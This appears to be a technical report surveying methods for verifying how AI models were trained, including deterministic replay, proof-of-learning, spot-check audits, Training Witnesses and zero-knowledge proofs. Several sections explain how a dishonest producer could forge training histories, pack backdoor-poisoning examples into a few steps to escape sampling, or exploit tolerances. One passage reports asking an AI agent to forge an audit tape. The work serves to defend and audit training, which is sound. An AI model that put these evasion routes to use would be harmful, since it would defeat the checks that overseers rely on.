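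One remedy for differences between GPU types is to compute in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer. The GPUs' results differ only in the lowest digits, so rounding usually gives the same number. The rounded numbers still differ when the results are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and an auditor with another type of GPU copies the decision.

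The auditor must copy the trainer's rounding decisions only for values near a boundary, where rounding switches from down to up. Suppose the trainer's GPU computes 3.0001 and rounds it down to 3, while the auditor's GPU computes 2.9999. Copying the decision to round down would give the auditor 2 instead of 3, so the trainer's log marks such values "ignore".

With the log, every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. The full ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its log would take up roughly 7.5 terabytes, for a model of 92 megabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions per step, but the trainer could not predict which ones.

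A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding directions to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives it little freedom, since it must still use the agreed data and settings and can't plant a backdoor of its choice. That is plausible, but 25 decisions per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run, and the researchers leave a full analysis to future work. They also don't settle how to extend the method to training on many GPUs at once.

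### The cost on one type of GPU

A more modest goal is to make a run repeat exactly on the same type of hardware, with the work divided in the same way. Developers have their own reasons to want this. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare training runs bit by bit to find bugs and hardware faults that averages such as the loss would hide. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that the industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice.

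Most operations can be made deterministic with little loss of speed. Large training batches keep a GPU busy without splitting individual sums, so developers can disable the kernels that split them. The backward pass of attention slows down more because processors have to wait to add to a shared total in a fixed order. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, this can cut the pass's throughput by 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work to reduce the waiting, which made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

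The slowdown is much smaller over a whole training step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 GPUs.

| Length of training text | Ordinary step | Bit-exact step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
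| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Attention accounts for most of the overhead, so training on much longer texts would probably have a higher overhead. On a $100 million run, an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% comes to $1.6 million to $8.2 million.

Communication between the GPUs added almost no overhead in these tests, but the overhead depends on how the developer divides the model. Large runs often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs, so the GPUs must add up partial results at every layer. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fast method of adding them on one server was not deterministic. The two deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

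A whole step would slow down by much less than that, because GPUs spend most of their time computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not measured the slowdown, but they suggest that the better setting could add 6–10% to the step time, or less if communication overlaps with computation. They propose a custom routine for the fixed layout of a single server, which might remove most of the slowdown.

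### The cost across different hardware

"Reproducible" can refer to different guarantees. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* applies the word to runs that repeat on the same hardware and software with a fixed seed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for results that are identical on different hardware.

Some tools provide the stronger guarantee for individual operations, but a training run needs it for every operation. An NVIDIA library can sum numbers identically on different GPUs, though this takes 20–30% longer for large sums on an H200. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs from the linear layers of trained models on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

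Donaghy and colleagues achieved this for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can recompute its training steps on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU and get the same bits. To make this possible, their software:

- adds every sum in a fixed order
- never fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation
- treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple GPUs do
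- computes each random number from the seed and its position, since the same seed gives different sequences on different chips
- fixes the order of the training data regardless of the number of GPUs

On six servers with eight H100s each, standard PyTorch code processed 1.136 million tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as the reproducible version, which processed 217,500. Hashing the state of the run at every step slowed the reproducible version further, to 169,400. Training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days, and at PyTorch's speed it would have taken about four.

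The gap would have been wider without 8-bit arithmetic. On one server, the reproducible 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, while the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower. The gap narrowed on six servers partly because a slow network limited PyTorch's speed, so a faster network might widen it again.

Zhu, Xin and colleagues propose a faster way for two programs to get identical results when they divide the work differently. Forcing both programs to add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%. Their system, Unimatch, removes the sums that depend on order. Where possible, it has each GPU compute complete outputs, so there are no partial results to add. Elsewhere it converts partial results to integers, which give the same total in any order. Steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with ordinary software. However, their tests compared the probabilities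 that two programs compute from the same weights, and repeating a training run also requires identical gradients. If the approach extends to gradients, an auditor could repeat a run without dividing the work exactly as the developer did.

### Exact equality or a tolerance

A verifier who recomputes training has to decide what counts as a match. Requiring exact equality catches even the smallest edit, as it does with quantized files. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. But the developer has to accept the overhead of deterministic training from the start, since nobody can add determinism to a finished run.

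The lower-overhead kind of determinism also requires the verifier to use the same type of GPU and software as the developer. This makes the rebuild less independent and therefore less convincing, because a flaw in a shared library would give both parties the same wrong weights. Using different hardware restores some independence, but with Open-1B's much higher overhead.

Requiring an exact match can also lead a verifier to reject an honest developer's run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate of silent hardware errors at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A training run like the one for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so it would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. One flipped bit can change all the later weights, so a full rebuild would very likely not match the original. They also warn that a dishonest developer could disguise deliberate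 changes as hardware errors.

The alternative is to accept recomputed weights θ′ if they are close enough to the recorded weights θ:

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ε

A verifier has to set the tolerance ε above the differences between honest runs, which grow as training continues. Checking each step separately, starting from the producer's own checkpoint, allows a much smaller ε, but a dishonest producer can then shift the weights by up to ε at every step. Over 100,000 steps, random errors of size ε would mostly cancel and add up to about √100,000 × ε, or 316ε, while deliberate shifts in the same direction could add up to 100,000ε. Training may amplify or shrink these differences, but the dishonest producer still has the advantage of choosing the direction.

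The mismatch in reinforcement learning suggests how large a tolerance might have to be. If two programs differ, without any tampering, by nearly as much as the effect of one training step, a tolerance large enough to allow that difference could also allow an undeclared step. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers forged training records that passed this kind of approximate comparison.

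Exact equality on the same type of GPU therefore seems the better standard for checking a claim about exactly which data a model trained on, with a separate investigation of any step that fails. A tolerance may be enough to catch cruder lies, such as a claim to have trained from scratch when the weights came from another model.

Even a deterministic run costs as much to rebuild as it did to train. Published estimates put the cost of training the largest Llama 3.1 model at $60 million to $120 million. Repeating the much smaller Open-1B run would take more than two years on a single H100. The verifier also needs the training data and code, which many producers won't share. A full rebuild is realistic for a job like Alder's 99-minute fine-tune, but for a large model a verifier can usually afford to recompute only selected steps.

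## Auditing a run by replaying parts of it

In a replay audit, an auditor recomputes only selected parts of a training run. The producer saves checkpoints during training. The auditor loads some of them, repeats the steps that followed, and compares the results with the producer's record. The audit provides little assurance if the producer can predict which steps the auditor will check.

### Proof-of-learning

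Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed an early version, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies finished weights has no history of how they came about, so a detailed history would support the real owner's claim. The trainer keeps:

- the weights at regular intervals
- the list of records in each batch, with a hash of their contents
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate

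The trainer encrypts this history for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look like draws from the stated distribution. If training started from another model, that model needs its own proof. Without these checks, a thief could fine-tune stolen weights for a few steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization.

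Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and reruns the few segments with the largest movements in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected a forged history to contain a conspicuous jump, because honest training changes the weights in small steps. The verifier accepts a segment if the recomputed weights lie within a fixed distance δ of the recorded checkpoint.

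*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed on two image models that forgers could exploit both the tolerance and the choice of segments. If a forger invents checkpoints that lie very close together, the recorded and recomputed movements are both smaller than the tolerance δ, so the verifier accepts the segment even if the two movements are unrelated. This worked even against a verifier who checked every segment. Because the selection rule was predictable, a forger could also honestly compute only the few large movements that the verifier would pick and make up the rest. Either forgery took far less computation than training the model.

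Comparing the error with the size of the movement rather than a fixed δ stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and concluded that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how neural networks learn. Later systems mostly avoid these two weaknesses by requiring exact matches or choosing segments at random.

Proof-of-learning also assumes that a cheater wants to spend less than honest training would cost. That assumption fits someone who stole a model, but a company hiding its use of copyrighted books has already paid for training and may also be willing to pay for a convincing false training history.

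### What a checkpoint remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for cheaper evidence that a checkpoint had trained on the declared data. They measured how well a model with weights W remembers an example d:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

A high score means the model predicts d better than comparable text it has never trained on. In a training run of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the average score for each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, then fell as training continued. The same pattern appeared in the open Pythia models and was clearer in larger ones, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion parameters.

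A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data that supposedly came just before it. Testing 1% of the examples was enough to expose checkpoints that the researchers had blended from other checkpoints instead of training. It also exposed a history that switched from one run to another halfway, because memorization of earlier data stopped abruptly at the switch. The test distinguished segments trained on all the declared data from segments where the researchers had left out as little as 5%. These checks add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any segments the verifier recomputes.

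Memorization tests can't rule out extra data, because a verifier can only test examples it has. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data as code from GitHub. The memorization scores looked the same as in an honest run. The weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and recomputing it revealed the addition, but both checks would have missed a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

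They also propose a way to tie the run to its dataset. The trainer computes the random seed as

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ r)

where H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples and r is a number that the trainer chooses. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one document gives an unrelated order, so a producer can't easily take a finished model and find a more respectable dataset that would have led to it. The method needs the data in advance, so it does not work for reinforcement learning.

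### How many steps to check

Suppose an auditor checks each step with probability p, and k of the steps are false. As with a TEE that spot-checks a GPU, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Checking 1% of steps | Checking 5% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | Over 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

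The formula does not include the length of the run. If an auditor checks 1% of the steps, five hundred false steps are as easy to find among a million as among ten thousand, although the longer run requires replaying a hundred times as many steps.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of arithmetic with measurements on models of up to 500,000 parameters. Their forger trained for part of the run and invented the rest, and the auditor replayed ten random segments. With 10% of the run invented, the formula predicted that up to 35% of forgeries would pass, and 31–49% did, depending on the type of model. With 30% invented, it predicted 3%, and 2–4% passed. No forgery passed when half the run was invented.

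One of the forgeries passed even though the auditor had drawn a partly invented segment. The forger had actually computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the tolerance was loose enough for the other 15 to pass. The formula assumes that every false step fails its check, which is another reason to prefer exact matches.

An auditor's chance of catching false steps depends on how the producer distributes them. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps is divided into 100 segments of 1,000. If the producer spreads 500 false steps evenly, replaying any one segment exposes some of them. If the producer puts all 500 in one segment, an auditor who replays one segment at random has a 1% chance of finding them. Replaying later segments does not help, because their steps may all be computed correctly from corrupted weights.

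Replaying only a sample of steps seriously limits an auditor's ability to detect backdoors. Liu and Sharma cite research finding that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of bad examples, regardless of how large the dataset is. A large run may use thousands of examples per batch, so an attacker might fit all the bad examples into one or two steps, and an auditor who checks 1% of steps would miss them about 98% of the time. Sampling is much better at testing a broad claim, such as that a company trained a model from scratch on the declared data.

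### Training Witnesses

To check a single step, an auditor needs the exact state before it. If the producer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the auditor has to replay about 500 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen one. Checking 1% of the steps in a 100,000-step run would then require recomputing most of the run.

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma published Training Witnesses, a system that avoids this by checking steps during training, while the state is still in memory. A recording program on the trainer's own machine picks the steps, replays them and writes a certificate called a tape. The verifier reads the tape and does no training.

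1. At the start, the program records digests of the initial state, the update rule and its own code. It also records a single-use number that identifies this attempt.
2. Before each step, it records a compact sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch.
3. After the step, it records the sketch and the hash for the new state.
4. It computes a pseudorandom number from these entries, the previous record and a secret. In the tests, this number selected about 1% of steps for replay. For a selected step, the program reruns the recorded update rule and compares the results.
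5. It adds the digest of the previous record, signs the new record with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key.

The trainer has to commit to the result of a step before it can know whether the program will replay that step. Because the records form a chain, the trainer can't change an earlier record without breaking the links that follow.

The update rule also needs protection, because a dishonest trainer could hide a dataset inside the code. The program captures and limits the size of the compiled update, which keeps no hidden state between steps, so any substantial new information has to enter through the recorded batches.

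#### The weight sketch

Storing a full copy of the weights at every step would be far too slow. For each weight matrix θ, the program instead computes

θQ

and records a digest of the result. Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than rows. If Q has a single column, each row of θ shrinks to one weighted sum. Changing one weight in the row changes the sum, but changing two can leave it the same. In general, if Q has l columns, anyone who wants to alter a row without changing its sketch has to alter at least l + 1 weights. A small, hidden edit to a few weights is therefore impossible.

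A verifier can also link the published model to the run by applying Q to the model and looking for the resulting digest on the tape.

#### Inclusion and exclusion queries

The program hashes each batch in two ways. A cryptographic hash fixes its exact contents. A rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens:

h = (d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L) mod p

where the d's are the tokens written as numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. The program can slide along the text cheaply, since each hash follows from the previous one by removing one token and adding another.

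To find out whether a model trained on a novel, a verifier hashes passages from the novel and looks for the hashes on the tape. A match shows that the passage was in a batch. If no passage matches, and the tape is sound, the model did not train on the novel in that form. With L set to 50, this search would find a 50-token quotation in the middle of someone else's web page, which a Merkle tree with one leaf per document can't do. It would still miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with a changed word in every sentence.

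An exclusion query covers only the run recorded on the tape, not the training of any base model that run started from. The rolling hashes also create a privacy risk, because anyone who has the tape and can guess a passage may be able to confirm that the trainer used it.

#### Costs and attack tests

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The system saves memory partly by subtracting the latest update to reconstruct the old weights, so the GPU does not have to hold two copies. The tape grows with the length of the run and the size of the model, but a verifier can check it as a stream on one processor core with a constant amount of memory.

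In the attack tests, the researchers replaced, added or removed training sequences while the program replayed 1% of steps. The program detected these changes with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, and its detection rates closely matched the theory. It was much better than Choi and colleagues' memorization test at finding added data. However, the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easiest to detect by sampling. An attacker who packed the same examples into a few steps would be much more likely to escape detection.

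The researchers also attacked the sketch directly, trying to alter a 100-million-parameter model's answers on chosen text while keeping its other answers and its sketch the same. Every attempt shown in their plots could be detected from the sketch.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. When the program replays a step, it compares the sketch, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight. If an attacker finds a change that leaves the first two intact, only the chosen weight can reveal it. If Q has 41 columns and the attacker changes 42 of 2 billion weights, the chance that a replayed step checks an altered weight is about one in 48 million. The tests suggest that such changes are hard to make useful, but the proof does not rule them out.

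#### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

The recording program holds the signing keys and runs on hardware that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate or alter it. A trainer who got hold of the keys could write a perfect tape for a run that never happened.

The evidence for this assumption is thin. The researchers gave the packaged software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false tape. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not do a full professional security audit, and a company with a valuable model to protect could put far more effort into breaking the program.

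The paper also offers a slower alternative, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly. The paper's security proofs assume this kind of attestation. Using it would remove the need to trust the obfuscation, but the reported overheads of 1.19 and 1.11 apply only to the faster, obfuscated version.

### Choosing what to store and when to check

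If an outside auditor replays training steps after the run has finished, storage largely determines the cost of the audit. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *ReplayAudit* that a checkpoint for replay has to include the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator state and the position in the data. If the checkpoint contained only the weights, an honest replay could produce different weights from the original run.

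Suppose Alder trains an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps and needs 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes per checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that replaying 29 random segments gives at least a 95% chance of catching a run in which 10% of the segments are false. The cost depends on the length of the segments:

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for all checkpoints | Share of the run to recompute |
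|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 terabytes | 29% |
| 100 | 112 terabytes | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,120 terabytes | 0.29% |

Alder doesn't have to keep everything until the end. In the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the trainer commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, learns which segments the auditor wants, and deletes the others. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the auditor announces a fixed total of ten segments and has drawn all ten, the trainer knows nobody will check the rest of the run. The auditor should instead select each segment independently with the same probability, so that past draws don't help the trainer predict future ones.

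The auditor should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the published weights. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol does not yet require this, so a trainer could submit genuine segments from one run and the finished model from another.

#### Who picks the steps

Neither the producer nor a fixed public rule should determine which steps the auditor replays. In Xia and colleagues' design, the provider commits to its records with a digest, and the auditor then selects the steps by combining that digest with the next number from a public randomness beacon. This is meant to prevent the provider from preparing several versions of the records and submitting whichever one draws the most convenient steps. Their main prototype used random numbers generated locally after the commitment, so it did not test the beacon.

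Retries are a similar problem. Checking 1% of the steps in a run with 100 false ones misses all of them about 37% of the time, so a trainer who could quietly abandon failed attempts would need fewer than three attempts on average to pass. Liu and Sharma therefore assume that the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Large runs crash so often that a verifier would need to let them resume from the last signed record.

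Concentrating on steps that look unusual can speed up an audit, but some checks should always be uniformly random. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the update, then drew most of the checks from the top 15% and the rest from the remaining steps. When they planted steps with four times the agreed learning rate, this reduced the median audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on how many they planted. When they planted skipped updates that did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. They also used their knowledge of the planted steps to set the number of checks, which a real auditor couldn't do. In addition, the provider reports the figures used for the ranking, so it can smooth them to hide unusual steps.

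In one short test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five, and planted three violations. The auditor drew ten steps to check and rejected the run at the eighth, where the provider had reported an update of size zero. By then it had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. In separate tests, they replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Recording the steps added less than 1% to the training time, but the settings that made exact replay possible brought the total slowdown for 7-billion-parameter models to between 13% and 50%.

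*OVIG* (2026) describes an alternative for producers who won't accept that slowdown. It compares gradients and allows for the variation measured between honest runs. This is easier to deploy, but it brings back a tolerance that a forger can try to exploit.

#### During the run or afterwards

An auditor who checks steps during training can stop a bad run early. *PoTS* (2025) proposes this for detecting backdoors. The auditor repeats a step just after the trainer has taken it and raises an alarm if the two resulting models differ by more than a set threshold. The trainer needs to store less, but the auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the data throughout training. An audit after training is easier to arrange and can respond to a specific complaint, provided the producer has kept the checkpoints.

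If an auditor has enough computing power to repeat the whole run, the auditor and trainer can find the source of a disagreement without exchanging all their checkpoints. In the protocol from Srivastava and colleagues, each builds a Merkle tree over their own checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare digests down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then recomputes only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is right, which also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation. A trainer who does not reveal a digest in time fails the audit.

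## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a model came from committed data by a stated procedure, and it doesn't reveal the data or the weights. The producer generates the proof, and anyone can check it in seconds without repeating the training. Unlike a replay audit, it doesn't require the producer to let somebody see its data, code and weights, or to run a recording program that outsiders trust.

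Zero-knowledge proofs of training still require far too much computation for a large training run. Researchers have proved single fine-tuning steps on models with 13 billion parameters, but each proof took roughly a thousand times as much computation as the step.

### What the proof establishes

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues' system, gives the verifier four public items: the digest of the starting weights, the commitment to the dataset, a digest of the training program (the loss, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and so on) and the digest of the final weights. The proof shows that the producer knows batches, gradients and optimizer states that lead from the starting weights to the final ones under that program, and that every record in those batches belongs to the committed dataset. Alder's claim would be roughly "we know 3,750 batches from dataset 9e02… that turn c06b… into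 7c4e… under the settings in `helpdesk.yaml`".

The conversations, gradients and optimizer states stay hidden. VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first published as *zkLoRA*, also hides the base model's weights.

Unlike a data manifest, a full proof would rule out undeclared data in the run, because any batch containing it would fail the membership check. But it wouldn't cover the data used to train `base-8b`, or other runs that Alder tried and dropped.

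### Turning a step into equations

The producer first writes the step as equations over a finite field, which here means whole numbers with arithmetic modulo a large prime. For one step of Alder's run, the equations would cover:

- the data, by hashing each conversation up to the root 9e02…
- the forward pass, where most layers multiply an input by a weight matrix, Z = XW
- the backward pass, where the gradient is another matrix product, G = XᵀD, with D the error passed back from later layers
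- the optimizer, for example m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g for Adam's running average m of the gradient g
- the digest of the new weights, from which the next step has to start

Checking all these equations one by one would take as long as the training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three techniques that avoid this. The first is a commitment, a short fingerprint of a large array. After sending it, the producer can't change the array but can prove what individual values it contains.

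The second technique, sumcheck, checks the matrix products. Each entry of a product is a long sum, and sumcheck lets a verifier confirm a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the producer claims that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. It labels them (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and commits to the formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y, which gives the number for each label.

1. The producer adds up f over both values of y and sends the result, g(x) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
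2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. Since g(5) = 14, the producer now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 14.
3. The producer sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, for which h(3) = 2. The producer uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 3) is also 2.

A producer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false g in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the random x would almost certainly expose the false g. Liao and colleagues choose x from a field with about 2²⁵⁴ values. The sum of four terms took two rounds, and a sum of 16,384 products would take 14. The verifier can also test one random combination of all the entries in a matrix instead of running a separate sumcheck for each entry.

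The third technique, a lookup, handles functions such as exponentials that are awkward to write as sums and products. The producer and verifier agree on a table of correct input–output pairs, and the producer proves that every pair it used is in the table. VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 rows, so it splits each softmax input into five parts to fit them.

The producer can derive each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be present to pick them. The hash gives the producer no practical way to choose a convenient number.

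Someone still has to review the equations, as they would review training code. If a programmer left out the equation linking the gradient to the new weights, a producer could get a valid proof for any weights.

### Why most systems use fixed point

Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter as it does on a GPU. Floating-point rounding is expensive to describe in field equations. Most systems therefore use fixed point, where the program multiplies every number by a scale S and rounds it to a whole number:

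x̄ = round(S · x)

After multiplying two numbers scaled by S, the program divides by S to restore the scale. With S = 2¹⁴ = 16,384, the number 0.1 becomes 1,638, which stands for 0.09998. A change of 0.00001 to a weight rounds to zero. Akgül and colleagues use 14 fractional bits by default and say that larger models may need 20 to keep Adam stable.

Training in fixed-point arithmetic gives slightly different weights than training in the GPU's usual arithmetic. A producer could release the fixed-point weights so that the proof matches the published model exactly, but it would have to train in a format that AI chips are not designed for.

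Akgül and colleagues instead accept each update if it falls within a set tolerance, and report that perplexity rose by only 2–3%. But the tolerance lets a dishonest producer steer the weights as much as an inexact replay audit does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the GPUs performed a particular sequence of operations.

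### Folding thousands of proofs into one

Alder's customers wouldn't want to check 3,750 separate proofs. Checking a proof is a computation, so the producer can write that computation as equations and prove that it checked two proofs successfully. The new proof covers steps 1 and 2 and confirms that step 2 started from the weights that step 1 produced. Another covers steps 3 and 4, and so on. Repeatedly combining proofs in pairs reduces the 3,750 proofs to one in 12 rounds.

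Akgül and colleagues report a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Folding makes verification easy, but the producer still has to prove every step first. The producer can spread that work over many machines, since each step's proof needs only the recorded state before and after it.

### Model sizes and costs so far

The first systems for neural networks handled small image models. According to Liao and colleagues, Sun and Zhang's zkDL (2023) could generate a proof in under a minute for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen (2024) added folding across training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step on the image model VGG-11.

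VeriLoRA handled much larger models by proving LoRA fine-tuning, though the proof must still cover the computation through the whole model, not just the adapter. On one A100 GPU, proving a step took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Computing the commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. Checking the proof for the larger model took 3.7 seconds.

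Each of those steps trained on a single example, while Alder's run uses batches of 64 conversations and makes two passes over 120,000 conversations. The run took about 13 GPU-hours. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving an adapter version of the run would take one GPU between 11 months and two years, not counting the commitments.

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so these times can't be compared fairly with VeriLoRA's, although they look much shorter.

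Much of the overhead arises because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems work with numbers about 256 bits long. The producer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one VeriLoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds up to about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory across all the layers, so the program handles one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

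Xia and colleagues found that proving values from the frozen base weights took about as long for 2,048 tokens as for 64, so this step takes less time per token in longer examples.

### Proving the result instead of the steps

Even a proof of every training step doesn't stop a producer from trying many random seeds and publishing a conveniently biased model. Partly for this reason, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove that the final model is close to the best possible model for the committed data, so that the choice of seed makes little difference.

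Their method is for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere, a standard inequality bounds the distance from the final weights w to the optimum w*:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / μ

A small gradient at the end of training is therefore enough to show that the model is near the optimum, however the producer trained it. The size of the statement to be proved doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the method doesn't work for language models.

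Liang and colleagues' method, which is for language models, also doesn't prove the training steps. The producer commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the producer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the commitment comes first, the producer can't tune the model to the auditor's choice. In benchmarks of individual operations, proving the main ones for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. Although they call the method a proof of training, it certifies only a test score and can't establish which data the model trained on.

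A proof can also cover the link between a model and its parent. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from its base only within set limits. For example, the change might have to be small, affect few weights, or have the low-rank form of a LoRA adapter. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that Alder's merge added only an adapter, without seeing either set of weights.

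### A blueprint for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose bringing proofs to the largest training runs by proving only sampled steps. Nobody has built the system. The researchers have measured a few components, but the overall cost and schedule are estimates.

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes a commitment H(H(spec) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(θ₀)), where R is a Merkle root and spec is a private, machine-readable description of one training step. The auditor picks random records from the dataset, and the trainer proves one complete step on them.
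2. During the run, a device that the auditor installs on the network hashes the messages between servers. Without it, all the records would come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened.
3. The GPUs also hash six arrays of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and the trainer adds the roots to a hash chain.
4. After the trainer has fixed part of the chain, the auditor picks a step and some random entries from its arrays. The trainer reloads the weights, reruns the step, and proves that the entries match the recorded hashes and follow from the declared operations.

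The trainer would store the weights from every step for a limited time so it could answer challenges. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.

Unlike the fixed-point systems, this design proves the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed. Each multiply-and-add takes about 90 equations, which is practical only because the proof covers a small sample. The trainer's GPU computes each matrix product in full, and the proof checks 4,605 of the product's entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. But a product with 8,192 rows and 16,384 columns has 134 million entries, and the chance of finding a single wrong one is about one in 29,000.

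The design is effectively a replay audit in which the auditor never sees the data or the weights, and its sample can miss a few false steps just as easily as an ordinary replay audit's can. The network device also can't observe messages between GPUs in the same server.

#### The cost and schedule estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that earlier methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, raising the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion. They estimate that their own design would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make training exactly repeatable. Earlier methods prove every operation, while their design proves only a sample, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

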